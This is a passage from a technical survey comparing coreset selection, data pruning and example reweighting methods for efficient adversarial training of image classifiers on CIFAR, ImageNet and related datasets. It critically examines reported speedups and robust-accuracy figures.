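Evidence from ordinary training is mixed. On CIFAR-10, Killamsetty and colleagues reported speedups of 6x, 2.5x and 1.5x with 10%, 30% and 50% of the data, and accuracy losses of 3, 1.2 and 0.2 percentage points. The survey's figures, from the DeepCore benchmark, are much worse for small subsets. With 10% of CIFAR-10, GLISTER reached 66.3% accuracy against 75.7% for random selection, and it did better than random selection only at 30% (90.9% against 90.2%). One likely reason for the difference is that Killamsetty and colleagues chose a new subset every 20 epochs,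 so their model saw much more than 10% of the data over a full run.

### Li and colleagues' results

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with two selectors, Adv-GLISTER and Adv-GRAD-MATCH, their adversarial version of GRAD-MATCH. They kept 30% of CIFAR-10 and 50% of CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, and chose a new subset every 20 epochs. They used both TRADES and MART, a related loss that gives extra weight to images the model misclassifies. The PGD figures below are for 50 steps, ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. They do not state a budget for AutoAttack, but judging by the results it was probably also 8/255. All runs lasted 100 epochs, and the speedups compare the time per epoch.

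| Data and loss | Training set | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | Full | 82.7 | 51.8 | 49.1 | 1 |
| | Adv-GLISTER, 30% | 77.6 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 3.45 |
| | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 30% | 75.7 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 3.01 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | Full | 81.0 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 1 |
| | Adv-GLISTER, 30% | 72.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 3.44 |
| | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 30% | 73.7 | 47.1 | 41.0 | 3.09 |
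| CIFAR-100, TRADES | Full | 55.9 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 1 |
| | Adv-GLISTER, 50% | 51.3 | 24.8 | 20.6 | 1.91 |
| | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 50% | 51.0 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 1.88 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | Full | 54.9 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 1 |
| | Adv-GLISTER, 50% | 46.4 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 2.02 |
| | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 50% | 48.1 | 26.1 | 21.2 | 2.00 |

These figures do not support the abstract's claim of "similar or superior" robust and clean accuracy. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.06% to 41.61% with Adv-GLISTER and to 42.19% with Adv-GRAD-MATCH, and clean accuracy fell by five to seven points. Pruning lowered AutoAttack accuracy in all eight comparisons. The drops in percentage points look smaller on CIFAR-100 because the baseline is lower. Relative to the TRADES baseline, pruning reduced robust accuracy by 12 to 13% on CIFAR-100, even though half the data remained, and by 14 to 15% on CIFAR-10.

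The claim of superiority fits only the results for MART on CIFAR-100. In that run, PGD accuracy rose by a point with Adv-GRAD-MATCH, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

Keeping more of CIFAR-10 reduced the loss in robust accuracy but did not eliminate it. With Adv-GLISTER and TRADES, PGD accuracy was 38.4% with 10% of the data, 46.1% with 30%, 48.2% with 50% and 49.4% with 70%, compared with 51.8% on the full set. This full-data baseline is well above the 44.2% in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, so Li and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how much pruning reduces robust accuracy.

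Choosing examples by held-out loss gave no consistent advantage over matching gradients. Adv-GRAD-MATCH had higher AutoAttack accuracy in three of the four settings, and Adv-GLISTER led by 0.15 points in the other. Li and colleagues did not test random subsets, although they question Kaufmann and colleagues' loss-based pruning because random subsets outperformed it.

### How fast was Adv-GLISTER?

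The speedup of 3.45 is suspiciously high. If the subset is 30% of all 50,000 images, an epoch on it can be at most 3.33 times as fast as an epoch on the full data, and choosing the subset takes extra time. If it is 30% of the 45,000 images left after the validation split, the maximum speedup is 3.70.

The 200-epoch runs suggest that the figure of 3.45 probably leaves out the selection time, so 2.93 is the better estimate for a whole run. In those runs, Adv-GLISTER was 3.15 times as fast as full training with four selections and 2.93 times as fast with nine. The difference implies that one selection takes about as long as 0.95 epochs on the full data. Without any selections, the speedup would have been about 3.35, almost exactly the ceiling for training on 30% of all the images. This calculation is rough, and the figures for Adv-GRAD-MATCH fit it less well.

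Selecting less often saved little time and lowered Adv-GLISTER's accuracy more than Adv-GRAD-MATCH's. With four selections instead of nine, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.4% for Adv-GLISTER and from 43.6% to 43.0% for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. Adv-GLISTER's estimate, which is based on one gradient step, may go out of date sooner than Adv-GRAD-MATCH's match to the whole training gradient.

Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points for Adv-GLISTER and 1.4 points for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. Accuracy with full-data training fell from 49.1% to 47.5%, probably because of robust overfitting. Both changes make pruning look better relative to full-data training at 200 epochs.

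### Bullet-Train: different attack effort for different images

Li and colleagues also compared pruning with a method that keeps every image in training but spends less on attacking most of them. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, divide the images in each batch into three groups according to how the current model classifies them:

- Outliers, which the model misclassifies even without an attack.
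- Boundary examples, which it classifies correctly until they are attacked.
- Robust examples, which it classifies correctly even under attack.

Hua and colleagues expected the boundary examples to matter most, because attacking an outlier makes an image the model already gets wrong harder, and a robust example is already far enough from the decision boundary. They tested this on MNIST by leaving one group at a time unattacked. Training with seven-step PGD on all the images gave 90.6% robust accuracy against a 100-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Without attacks on the boundary examples, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%. Leaving the robust examples unattacked lowered the best result to 89.2%, and leaving the outliers unattacked raised it by a percentage point.

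Sorting the images exactly would require the attacks that the method is meant to avoid, so Bullet-Train estimates the groups from the model's predictions on clean images. It scores each image by the variance of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the model is confident, and makes the score negative if the prediction is wrong. Images with negative scores count as outliers. Of the others, those with the highest scores count as robust, and their number depends on the model's robust accuracy on recent batches. The rest count as boundary examples.

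In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, boundary examples received ten attack steps, robust examples two and outliers none. The groups averaged 28%, 54% and 18% of the images, so the mean was about 3.9 steps per image instead of ten. A wide 34-layer network trained this way with TRADES had 56.4% accuracy against PGD-20 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with 56.6% for standard TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.9%, and training was 2.2 times as fast.

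Reducing the number of attack steps equally for every image worked less well than Bullet-Train. When Hua and colleagues used two steps for all images, training was 3.0 times as fast, but robust accuracy fell to 50.6%. Bullet-Train reached 55.9% robust accuracy at the same speedup when boundary examples received three steps and robust examples two. This is good evidence that it matters which images receive more attack steps, at least when accuracy is measured with PGD.

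Li and colleagues added results for AutoAttack, on ResNet-18. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, with the speedup in brackets.

| Data and loss | Full data | Bullet-Train alone | With Adv-GLISTER | With Adv-GRAD-MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.06 | 47.93 (2.16) | 40.77 (5.66) | 41.94 (4.76) |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.94 | 43.77 (1.65) | 38.99 (5.12) | 39.53 (4.27) |
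| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 23.39 | 23.85 (2.23) | 20.02 (3.67) | 20.17 (3.67) |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 22.66 | 21.55 (1.64) | 18.21 (3.07) | 18.68 (2.72) |

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Bullet-Train alone lost 1.1 points and more than halved the training time. On CIFAR-100 it was faster and more accurate than either method of pruning half the data. With MART on CIFAR-10, it lost 3.2 points. It also gave less protection against larger perturbations. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy at 16/255 was 16.1% with Bullet-Train, 19.4% with standard training, and 16.5% and 17.5% with the two pruning methods. Li and colleagues present the pruned results at 16/255 as an improvement, but they are better only than Bullet-Train's.

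Combining the methods gave the largest speedups, but most of the accuracy loss came from pruning. Adding Bullet-Train to Adv-GLISTER on CIFAR-10 with TRADES lowered AutoAttack accuracy by another 0.8 points, to 40.77%, and raised the speedup from 3.45x to 5.66x. The combined speedup is less than 7.5x, the product of the two separate speedups, perhaps because models trained on pruned data have fewer robust examples, which Bullet-Train can attack with less computation.

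### Choosing without labels

Both of Li and colleagues' selectors need labels to compute the loss, but contrastive learning trains a network without them. It makes two random variants of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to represent the two variants similarly and different images differently. In adversarial contrastive learning, PGD perturbs both variants to make this harder. The trained network is then a starting point for other tasks, which may need only a small amount of labelled data.

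*Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial contrastive learning takes 42.8 hours for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.2 hours for PGD training with labels. The contrastive method takes longer mainly because it runs for 1,000 epochs. Using one-step attacks halved the time, but a linear classifier trained on top of the resulting network had 0% accuracy against AutoAttack.

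Their alternative, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), keeps the two-level structure of GLISTER but replaces the held-out loss with a quantity that needs no labels, the representational divergence:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here h_θ(x) is the network's representation of the image x, and d measures the difference between two representations, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is small if no perturbation within the budget changes the representation much. A network that represented every image identically would have zero divergence but be useless, and the contrastive training loss penalises that.

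The search works on batches of 512 images:

1. Compute the gradient of the adversarial contrastive loss for every batch, using three attack steps instead of the five used in training.
2. Compute the gradient of the representational divergence on the held-out images.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest dot product with the held-out gradient.
4. Move a copy of the model one step along the chosen batch's gradient.
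5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the subset is full.

Training starts with 100 epochs on all the data, and then the program runs this search every 20 epochs.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy search. Let G(S) be minus the held-out divergence after one step on S. Adding a batch can make G worse, which the standard theorem for greedy search does not allow, so they add a constant σ for every example in the subset. This does not change which subset of a given size is best. The new function always increases and is weakly submodular, meaning that the diminishing-returns property holds up to a factor γ, which is at least γ* = 1/(2σ − 1). For a subset of k examples, the search then achieves

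$$G(\hat S)\ \ge\ G^*-(G^*+k\sigma)\,e^{-\gamma^*}$$

where G* is the best possible value. The guarantee is very weak, because σ grows with the size of the gradients and of the held-out set. Suppose the best subset of 5,000 images gives a total divergence of 500. With σ = 10, the theorem promises only that the search will find one with a divergence below about 47,500. The case for RCS has to rest on experiments.

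### Time saved and robustness transferred

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 after contrastive training on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data. Each result uses a linear classifier trained on clean images on top of the frozen network.

| Data kept | RCS: hours | RCS: AutoAttack (%) | Random: hours | Random: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.8 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| 20% | 13.0 | 37.2 | 11.8 | 29.9 |
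| 10% | 9.3 | 34.3 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 32.5 | 6.5 | 23.0 |

With a fifth of the data, RCS was 3.3 times as fast as full training, and robust accuracy was two points lower. Extending the warm start to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy to 39.0%, almost matching full training, but training then took 19.6 hours. When RCS selected a fifth of the data for DynACL, a newer form of adversarial contrastive learning, robust accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 44.3%.

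RCS also made adversarial contrastive learning on ImageNet-1K practical. Xu and colleagues estimated that training on all of its more than one million images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, would take 650 hours on four GPUs. Training on 5% of the data chosen by RCS took 112 hours, compared with 94 hours for a random 5% and 147 hours for ordinary contrastive learning on the full set. They then transferred the networks to CIFAR-10. When they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on attacked images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.1% with RCS and 27.1% with random selection. When they updated the whole network with adversarial training, accuracy was 52.2% with RCS, 50.1% with random selection and 49.7% with ordinary contrastive learning. Robust pre-training therefore matters much less if the later task includes full adversarial training.

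Xu and colleagues also applied RCS to adversarial training with labels and compared it with Dolatabadi and colleagues' gradient-based selection. With TRADES on 20% of CIFAR-10, RCS reached 51.8% accuracy against PGD-20 in 161 minutes, and gradient-based selection reached 51.5% in 193 minutes. Training on the full dataset reached 54.4% in 332 minutes. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the choice between the two criteria made little difference to robustness.

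The large lead of RCS over random selection is harder to explain. In PGD training with labels, using 5% of CIFAR-10 chosen by RCS gave 49.5% accuracy against PGD-20, while a random 5% gave 32.7% and a random 20% gave 35.7%. All these runs began with 30 epochs on the full data. The gap is surprising because RCS chooses among random batches of 512 images, which differ little from one another, so the choice should have a limited effect. The random runs may have scored so low because they used one fixed subset and overfitted to it, while RCS chose a new subset every ten epochs. Xu and colleagues describe random selection as a substitute for the RCS step, which implies new random draws, but they took its implementation from an existing software library. If that code kept the first subset, much of the apparent benefit of RCS comes from changing the data during training.

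## Should the hard examples be dropped, or the easy ones?

Gradient matching and selection by held-out loss both need a solver and repeated attacks on the whole training set. A simpler approach is to score every example for difficulty and keep either the hardest or the easiest. Researchers disagree about which to keep. Some argue that a model learns robustness mainly from examples near the decision boundary, so the easy examples matter least. Others argue that a model can learn the hardest examples only by memorising them, which makes it less robust on the rest.

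### The case for examples near the boundary

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that because networks have limited capacity, they should concentrate on the images that shape the decision boundary. Adversarial training has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each image, and in their tests even large networks did not reach zero error on attacked CIFAR-10 training images within 100 epochs. As training proceeds, more images withstand the attack and come to dominate the updates, which they see as a cause of robust overfitting. They compare their approach to support vector machines, classifiers in which the training points nearest the boundary determine where it lies.

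Their method, GAIRAT, weights the loss of each attacked image by κ, the number of PGD steps the image withstands before the model misclassifies it:

$$\omega(\kappa)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\!\left(\lambda+5\left(1-\frac{2\kappa}{K}\right)\right)\right]$$

K is the total number of steps and λ is a constant. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings as K = 10 and λ = −1, which simplifies the weight to ½[1 + tanh(4 − κ)]. The weight is 0.9997 for an image that the model misclassifies even without an attack, 0.5 for one that withstands four steps, and 0.000006 for one that withstands all ten.

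GAIRAT therefore comes close to dropping the easiest images from the loss. This saves no time, because GAIRAT still attacks those images to find κ, but it does test whether a model can do without them. Some forms of selective adversarial training follow the same reasoning and attack only the images with a small margin.

GAIRAT's first results on CIFAR-10 looked strong. With a perturbation budget of about 8/255, it raised the PGD-20 accuracy of a wide 32-layer network from 52.0% to 57.8% at the best checkpoint, while clean accuracy fell by only about a point. For the final models, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.8%.

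### What happened under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the attack only by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before the softmax. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the model's predictions don't change, but it alters the gradients that PGD follows. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 43.9%, and to 43.3% with more steps and restarts. Scaling the scores only weakened the attack on the model trained with ordinary PGD, whose lowest accuracy was 46.1%.

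Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent gain to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients fail to lead the attack to them. Running PGD for 200 steps did not reveal the problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks.

Fakorede and colleagues then compared several weighting methods under AutoAttack. MAIL weights each image by the gap between the model's probability for the true class and its probability for the strongest rival class. Their own method, VIR, uses the weight

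$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p}\cdot D+\beta$$

where p is the model's probability for the true class of the clean image, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, and α, β and γ are constants. The weight is highest for images that the model is unsure about and whose prediction an attack changes a lot. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 at the same budget.

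| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.6 | 47.9 | 24.8 | 45.9 | 18.1 |
| PGD with GAIRAT | 54.9 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 37.3 | 12.9 |
| PGD with MAIL | 55.3 | 44.2 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 17.6 |
| PGD with VIR | 56.4 | 48.2 | 24.7 | 45.9 | 18.4 |
| TRADES | 52.1 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
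| TRADES with VIR | 54.9 | 51.0 | 26.3 | 50.1 | 18.7 |

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT, MAIL and VIR were all three to five points more accurate than PGD training against PGD attacks. Against AutoAttack, GAIRAT was 15 points worse than PGD training, MAIL was nearly four points worse, and VIR was about level. Fakorede and colleagues suspect that GAIRAT and MAIL reduce the influence of easy examples too much. When they weighted images only by the model's uncertainty (the factor with p), accuracy rose by 2.9 points against PGD-100 and fell by 2.4 points against AutoAttack.

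TRADES with VIR is the one clear success, but it also used a heavier robustness penalty than ordinary TRADES. Fakorede and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 4 for ordinary TRADES on ResNet-18. With VIR they multiplied it by 5 and, from epoch 76, also by an image weight of at least 1.6, so the total multiplier was at least 8 for every image, easy or hard. A heavier penalty usually lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness, and clean accuracy did fall, from 83.6% to 82.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.1% to 89.2% on SVHN. Some of the gain may therefore come from the heavier penalty overall rather than from the extra weight on hard examples.

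### Memorised examples and robust overfitting

The evidence against hard examples comes first from studies of overfitting. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run. They then trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. PGD training led to robust overfitting on the random set but not on the easiest set. It failed on the hardest set, although ordinary training on the same number of hard images gave reasonable test accuracy.

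They also tracked ten difficulty groups while training on the full dataset. The model fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while robust test error rose. The timing alone does not prove that the hard images caused the rise, but together with the subset experiment it is good evidence that they did.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, training on harder data gives lower robust test accuracy and that the gap widens as the perturbation budget grows. Their proof relies on the fact that support vectors, the points nearest the boundary, determine where it lies, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite in favour of boundary examples. Anything unrepresentative about those points therefore affects the classifier.

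When they added training images from easiest to hardest, more data improved the model, but only with early stopping, so they do not conclude that hard images are useless. The harm seems to come from fitting hard images completely, which early stopping prevents without removing any of them.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, measure memorisation directly. An image's memorisation value is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability for a model trained on all the other images. If the two probabilities are 100% and 30%, the value is 0.7, and the model has mostly memorised the label. They call CIFAR-100 training images with a value above 0.15 atypical, and about 40% of the training images meet that threshold.

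During PGD training, ResNet-18 learned to classify about 80% of the atypical training images correctly under attack. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10% throughout. Training on all the atypical images instead of none also lowered the final model's accuracy on typical test images, from 92% to 85% clean and from 52% to 44% robust.

In one of their examples, a model that memorises a plate that looks like an apple may start to mistake apples for plates. They found no such damage in ordinary training. However, the figures of 52% and 44% are for final models, so early stopping might have narrowed the gap. The figures also leave out the atypical test images, which a deployed model would have to classify too.

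### EasyCore: keeping the images with small input gradients

Ramesh and colleagues turned this view into a pruning method, EasyCore. It scores each image by its average input gradient norm (AIGN):

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\nabla_x\,\ell_i(x,y)\right\|_2$$

Here N is the number of epochs, ℓ_i is the model's loss at epoch i, and the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation of Euclidean length r can raise the loss by about r times the length of the gradient. If r is 0.5, the loss can rise by about 0.05 for an image with a gradient of length 0.1, and by about 1 for an image with a gradient of length 2.

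The method has five steps:

1. Train one model on the full dataset and save a copy after every epoch.
2. Compute the length of each image's input gradient with every saved copy.
3. Average these lengths for each image.
4. Keep the images with the lowest averages, up to the chosen subset fraction.
5. Run adversarial training on this fixed subset, without a warm start.

Ramesh and colleagues argue that training on easy images gives a smoother decision boundary, and that this leaves the remaining images further from it.

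They compared EasyCore with uniform (random) subsets and with two adversarial versions of CRAIG, the greedy gradient-matching method. One version selects a subset once, using a model after 30 epochs of adversarial training. The other starts from the same subset but selects a new one every 20 epochs. The table gives percentage accuracy against PGD-20 at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES.

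| Data | Subset fraction | EasyCore | Uniform | CRAIG, selected once | CRAIG, reselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 28.4 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| | 20% | 38.7 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |
| | 40% | 44.5 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| | 60% | 48.0 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 11.9 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| | 20% | 19.9 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| | 40% | 23.5 | 19.2 | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| | 60% | 25.5 | 22.4 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

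EasyCore beat uniform selection in every comparison, by 1.7 points with 60% of CIFAR-10 and by nearly six points with 20% of CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy was also higher, except with 5% of CIFAR-10. Its lead was mostly larger for small subsets, which suggests that easy examples are better to keep when data are scarce.

Whether EasyCore beats reselected coresets depends on the dataset. Reselection was about two points ahead on CIFAR-10 with 5% or 20% of the data, while EasyCore was well ahead throughout on CIFAR-100. Ramesh and colleagues think that reselection lets hard images back into the subset, and that this does more damage on CIFAR-100 because it has more of them. Their comparison puts CRAIG at a disadvantage by leaving out the warm start that Dolatabadi and colleagues used.

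All these results use PGD-20, and GAIRAT showed how misleading PGD can be when a method changes which examples influence the model. EasyCore gives every image it keeps the same weight, so it may be less prone to gradient masking, but only a stronger attack could show whether it is. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained with TRADES on the full data, so it shows that easy subsets beat random ones, but not how much pruning reduces robustness.

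On ImageNet-100 the advantage disappeared as the subset grew, apparently because the harder images became useful once there was enough data. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, EasyCore was ahead of uniform selection with 5% of the data (22.4% against 19.2%) and with 20% (43.7% against 41.8%), but behind with 40% (51.7% against 52.8%).

Ramesh and colleagues report that reselected CRAIG took about twice as long as EasyCore with 5% of the data and 1.08 times as long with 60%, but these timings exclude preparation for both methods, including EasyCore's scoring run. Suppose the scoring run lasted 300 epochs, like their ordinary training runs on CIFAR-10. It would then need 30 million forward-backward passes, counting both training and scoring. Full adversarial training with ten attack steps needs 55 million over 100 epochs, and training on 20% of the data needs 11 million. Including the scoring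 run would reduce the speedup from the 20% subset from 5 times to about 1.3 times, and a 60% subset would take longer than full training. A shorter scoring run would reduce this overhead, as would reusing the scores for many models.

### A model in which hard examples cannot teach robustness

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why pruning hard examples might help. They first consider how an attack affects examples at different distances from a linear boundary. With the logistic loss and inputs of similar size, the gradient for a correctly classified example at distance d is proportional to 1/(1 + e^d). This is 0.27 for a hard example at distance 1 and 0.02 for an easy one at distance 4. An attack that moves both one unit closer to the boundary makes both harder, raising the values to 0.50 and 0.05 and widening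 the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.45.

Their main model has two classes, +1 and −1, and three kinds of feature. The table shows each feature's average value for class +1. The signs are reversed for class −1. Every nonzero feature has random noise with variance 1.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | Hard example, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust | βη | βη | βη |
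| Memorised | 0 | η | βη |

The budget ε lies between βη and η, so an attack can reverse the average of a non-robust feature but not of a robust one. Hard examples have no robust feature. In training they have a memorised feature that looks robust, but on unseen hard examples this feature is as weak as the non-robust ones.

Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples gives the non-robust features zero weight, the robust feature a weight of m/√(m² + n²), and the memorised feature a weight of n/√(m² + n²). Each added hard example therefore shifts weight from the robust feature to the memorised one. Lee and colleagues prove that, as n grows, both clean and robust accuracy fall on normal test examples, while on unseen hard examples clean accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls. If normal examples greatly outnumber hard ones, overall clean accuracy rises with n, so pruning hard examples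 should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

The proofs assume that the classifier also has a constant bias b, which is not zero and does not change with n. Robust accuracy on normal examples is then

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For η = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 81.2% without hard examples and 78.6% with equal numbers of both kinds. With four normal examples for each hard one, it falls by only 0.2 points. If b is zero, which is the natural value for two symmetrical classes, it stays at 84.1% however many hard examples there are. The theorems thus give a direction for the effect but little reason to expect a large one. They also build in the key assumption, that nothing robust can be learned from a hard example.

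### Testing the assumption

Lee and colleagues tested that assumption on CIFAR-10. They scored each training image by how often the model misclassified it without an attack during training, and measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, another strong attack. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on all the data classified nearly all of the 5,000 hardest training images correctly under attack, but a model trained without those images got 0% of them right. A model trained without the 5,000 easiest images still did well on them. Part of this contrast follows from the definition, since the hardest images are the ones that models keep getting wrong.

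In another test, they trained only on the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was almost the same, at 77.6% and 78.5% respectively. After PGD training at 8/255, the easy images gave 39.56% robust accuracy and the hard ones 8.68%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Their hard set has many more images from some classes than others, which could have contributed, but Liu and colleagues saw PGD training fail on a hard set with balanced classes. The hard images did better with a smaller perturbation budget, giving 22.5% robust accuracy at 2/255.

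Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust accuracy (46.1% against 45.7%), but clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.3%. The correct labels of these images evidently helped the model classify clean images but had almost no effect on its robustness.

### How much does removing hard images help?

Lee and colleagues then removed 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
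|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing the easiest lowered robust accuracy by 2.1 points, which agrees with the poor AutoAttack results for GAIRAT. Robust accuracy improved as more hard images were removed, up to about 20% of the data, and then declined. The best share to remove also depended on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, removing even the hardest 10% slightly lowered robust accuracy with both PGD training and TRADES.

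These gains came with little reduction in training time. In the experiments that varied the share of images removed, training used all the images until epoch 90 of 110, then continued without the hard ones. Removing a fifth of the images on that schedule saves less than 4% of the passes. Removing them from the start would speed up training by a factor of at most 1.25. A larger speedup would require removing more images, and only so many can be removed without harming robustness.

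In one test, Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start, and the final PGD model's robust accuracy rose from 46.1% to 48.8%. Both figures are below the full-data model's 51.80% in the table. Much of the gain from early pruning may therefore come from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping also does.

Pruning hard examples also seems to help partly by removing more images from the difficult classes, rather than by removing the worst images of every class. With TRADES, removing the hardest 10% of images raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to between 54.25% and 54.64%, depending on which of four difficulty scores was used. Removing the same number of images from each class gave between 53.97% and 54.22%, about the same as no pruning.

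### Softening labels instead of removing images

Lee and colleagues prefer label smoothing to removal because the right cut-off varies with the dataset and the budget, and because removal sacrifices clean accuracy. Label smoothing tells the model to be less than certain of the correct class. A photograph of a cat might have a target of 90% for "cat", with the other 10% spread over the remaining classes. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), smooths the labels of hard images more:

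1. During the first 90 epochs, count how often the model misclassifies each clean image.
2. Rescale the counts to a score s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
3. Set the target for the correct class to 1 − (1 − λ)s and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used λ = 0.5. The easiest image keeps a target probability of 100% for its own class, while the hardest has 50% for its own class and about 5.6% for each of the other nine. The model can still learn which class a hard image resembles, but training doesn't reward it for becoming certain of the label.

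With PGD training, DPLS reached 54.03% robust and 87.13% clean accuracy, compared with 52.56% and 86.44% for removing the hardest 10%. Smoothing all labels equally, by DPLS's average amount, gave 51.99% robust accuracy. Reducing the weight of hard images in the loss gave 53.2% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy. DPLS also had higher robust accuracy than removal on CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (a small set of larger photographs). On SVHN with PGD training, its accuracy was 76.5% under PGD and 42.0% under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues note that this gap resembles gradient masking, although 42.0% is well above the baseline of 35.2%.

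The theory behind DPLS is less convincing than the results. Lee and colleagues state that the best target for each example is proportional to the strength of its robust feature. But the quantity they minimise is linear in the targets, and each target can vary only between 0.5 and 1, so the minimum lies at one end of that range. Each example would therefore get either a full label or a target of 0.5, which in a two-class problem gives no information about its class, and the result would be a cut-off much like pruning. The experiments support proportional smoothing, but it does not follow from the proof. DPLS also saves no computation, because it keeps every image in training and attacks each one.

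### What counts as hard

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions.

| Work | An example is hard if | When it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | PGD needs few steps to change its class | At each update |
| Fakorede and colleagues | The model gives its class a low probability and an attack changes the prediction a lot | At each update |
| Liu and colleagues | Its average loss under attack is high | Over a whole run |
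| Xu, Liu and colleagues | Models classify it correctly only after training on it | By comparing trained models |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Its loss is sensitive to small changes in the pixels | Over a separate run |
| Lee and colleagues | The model often misclassifies it without an attack | Over the first 90 epochs |

GAIRAT treats two kinds of image as hard and gives both nearly the maximum weight. A correctly classified image that fails after one attack step is close to the boundary, while an image that the model misclassifies without an attack may be atypical or mislabelled. Of the two, only the boundary images were worth attacking in Hua and colleagues' MNIST experiments. People who favour keeping hard examples and people who favour pruning them could both be right if the first group means boundary images and the second means images misclassified without an attack.

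The choice also depends on when difficulty is measured. An image may be near the boundary at epoch 40 and easy by epoch 90, and a weight that changes at each update can adjust accordingly. A score averaged over a run picks out images that stay difficult, which the model is more likely to have to memorise. Pruning by loss at a single early epoch, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, cannot distinguish these images from those that are difficult only early in training.

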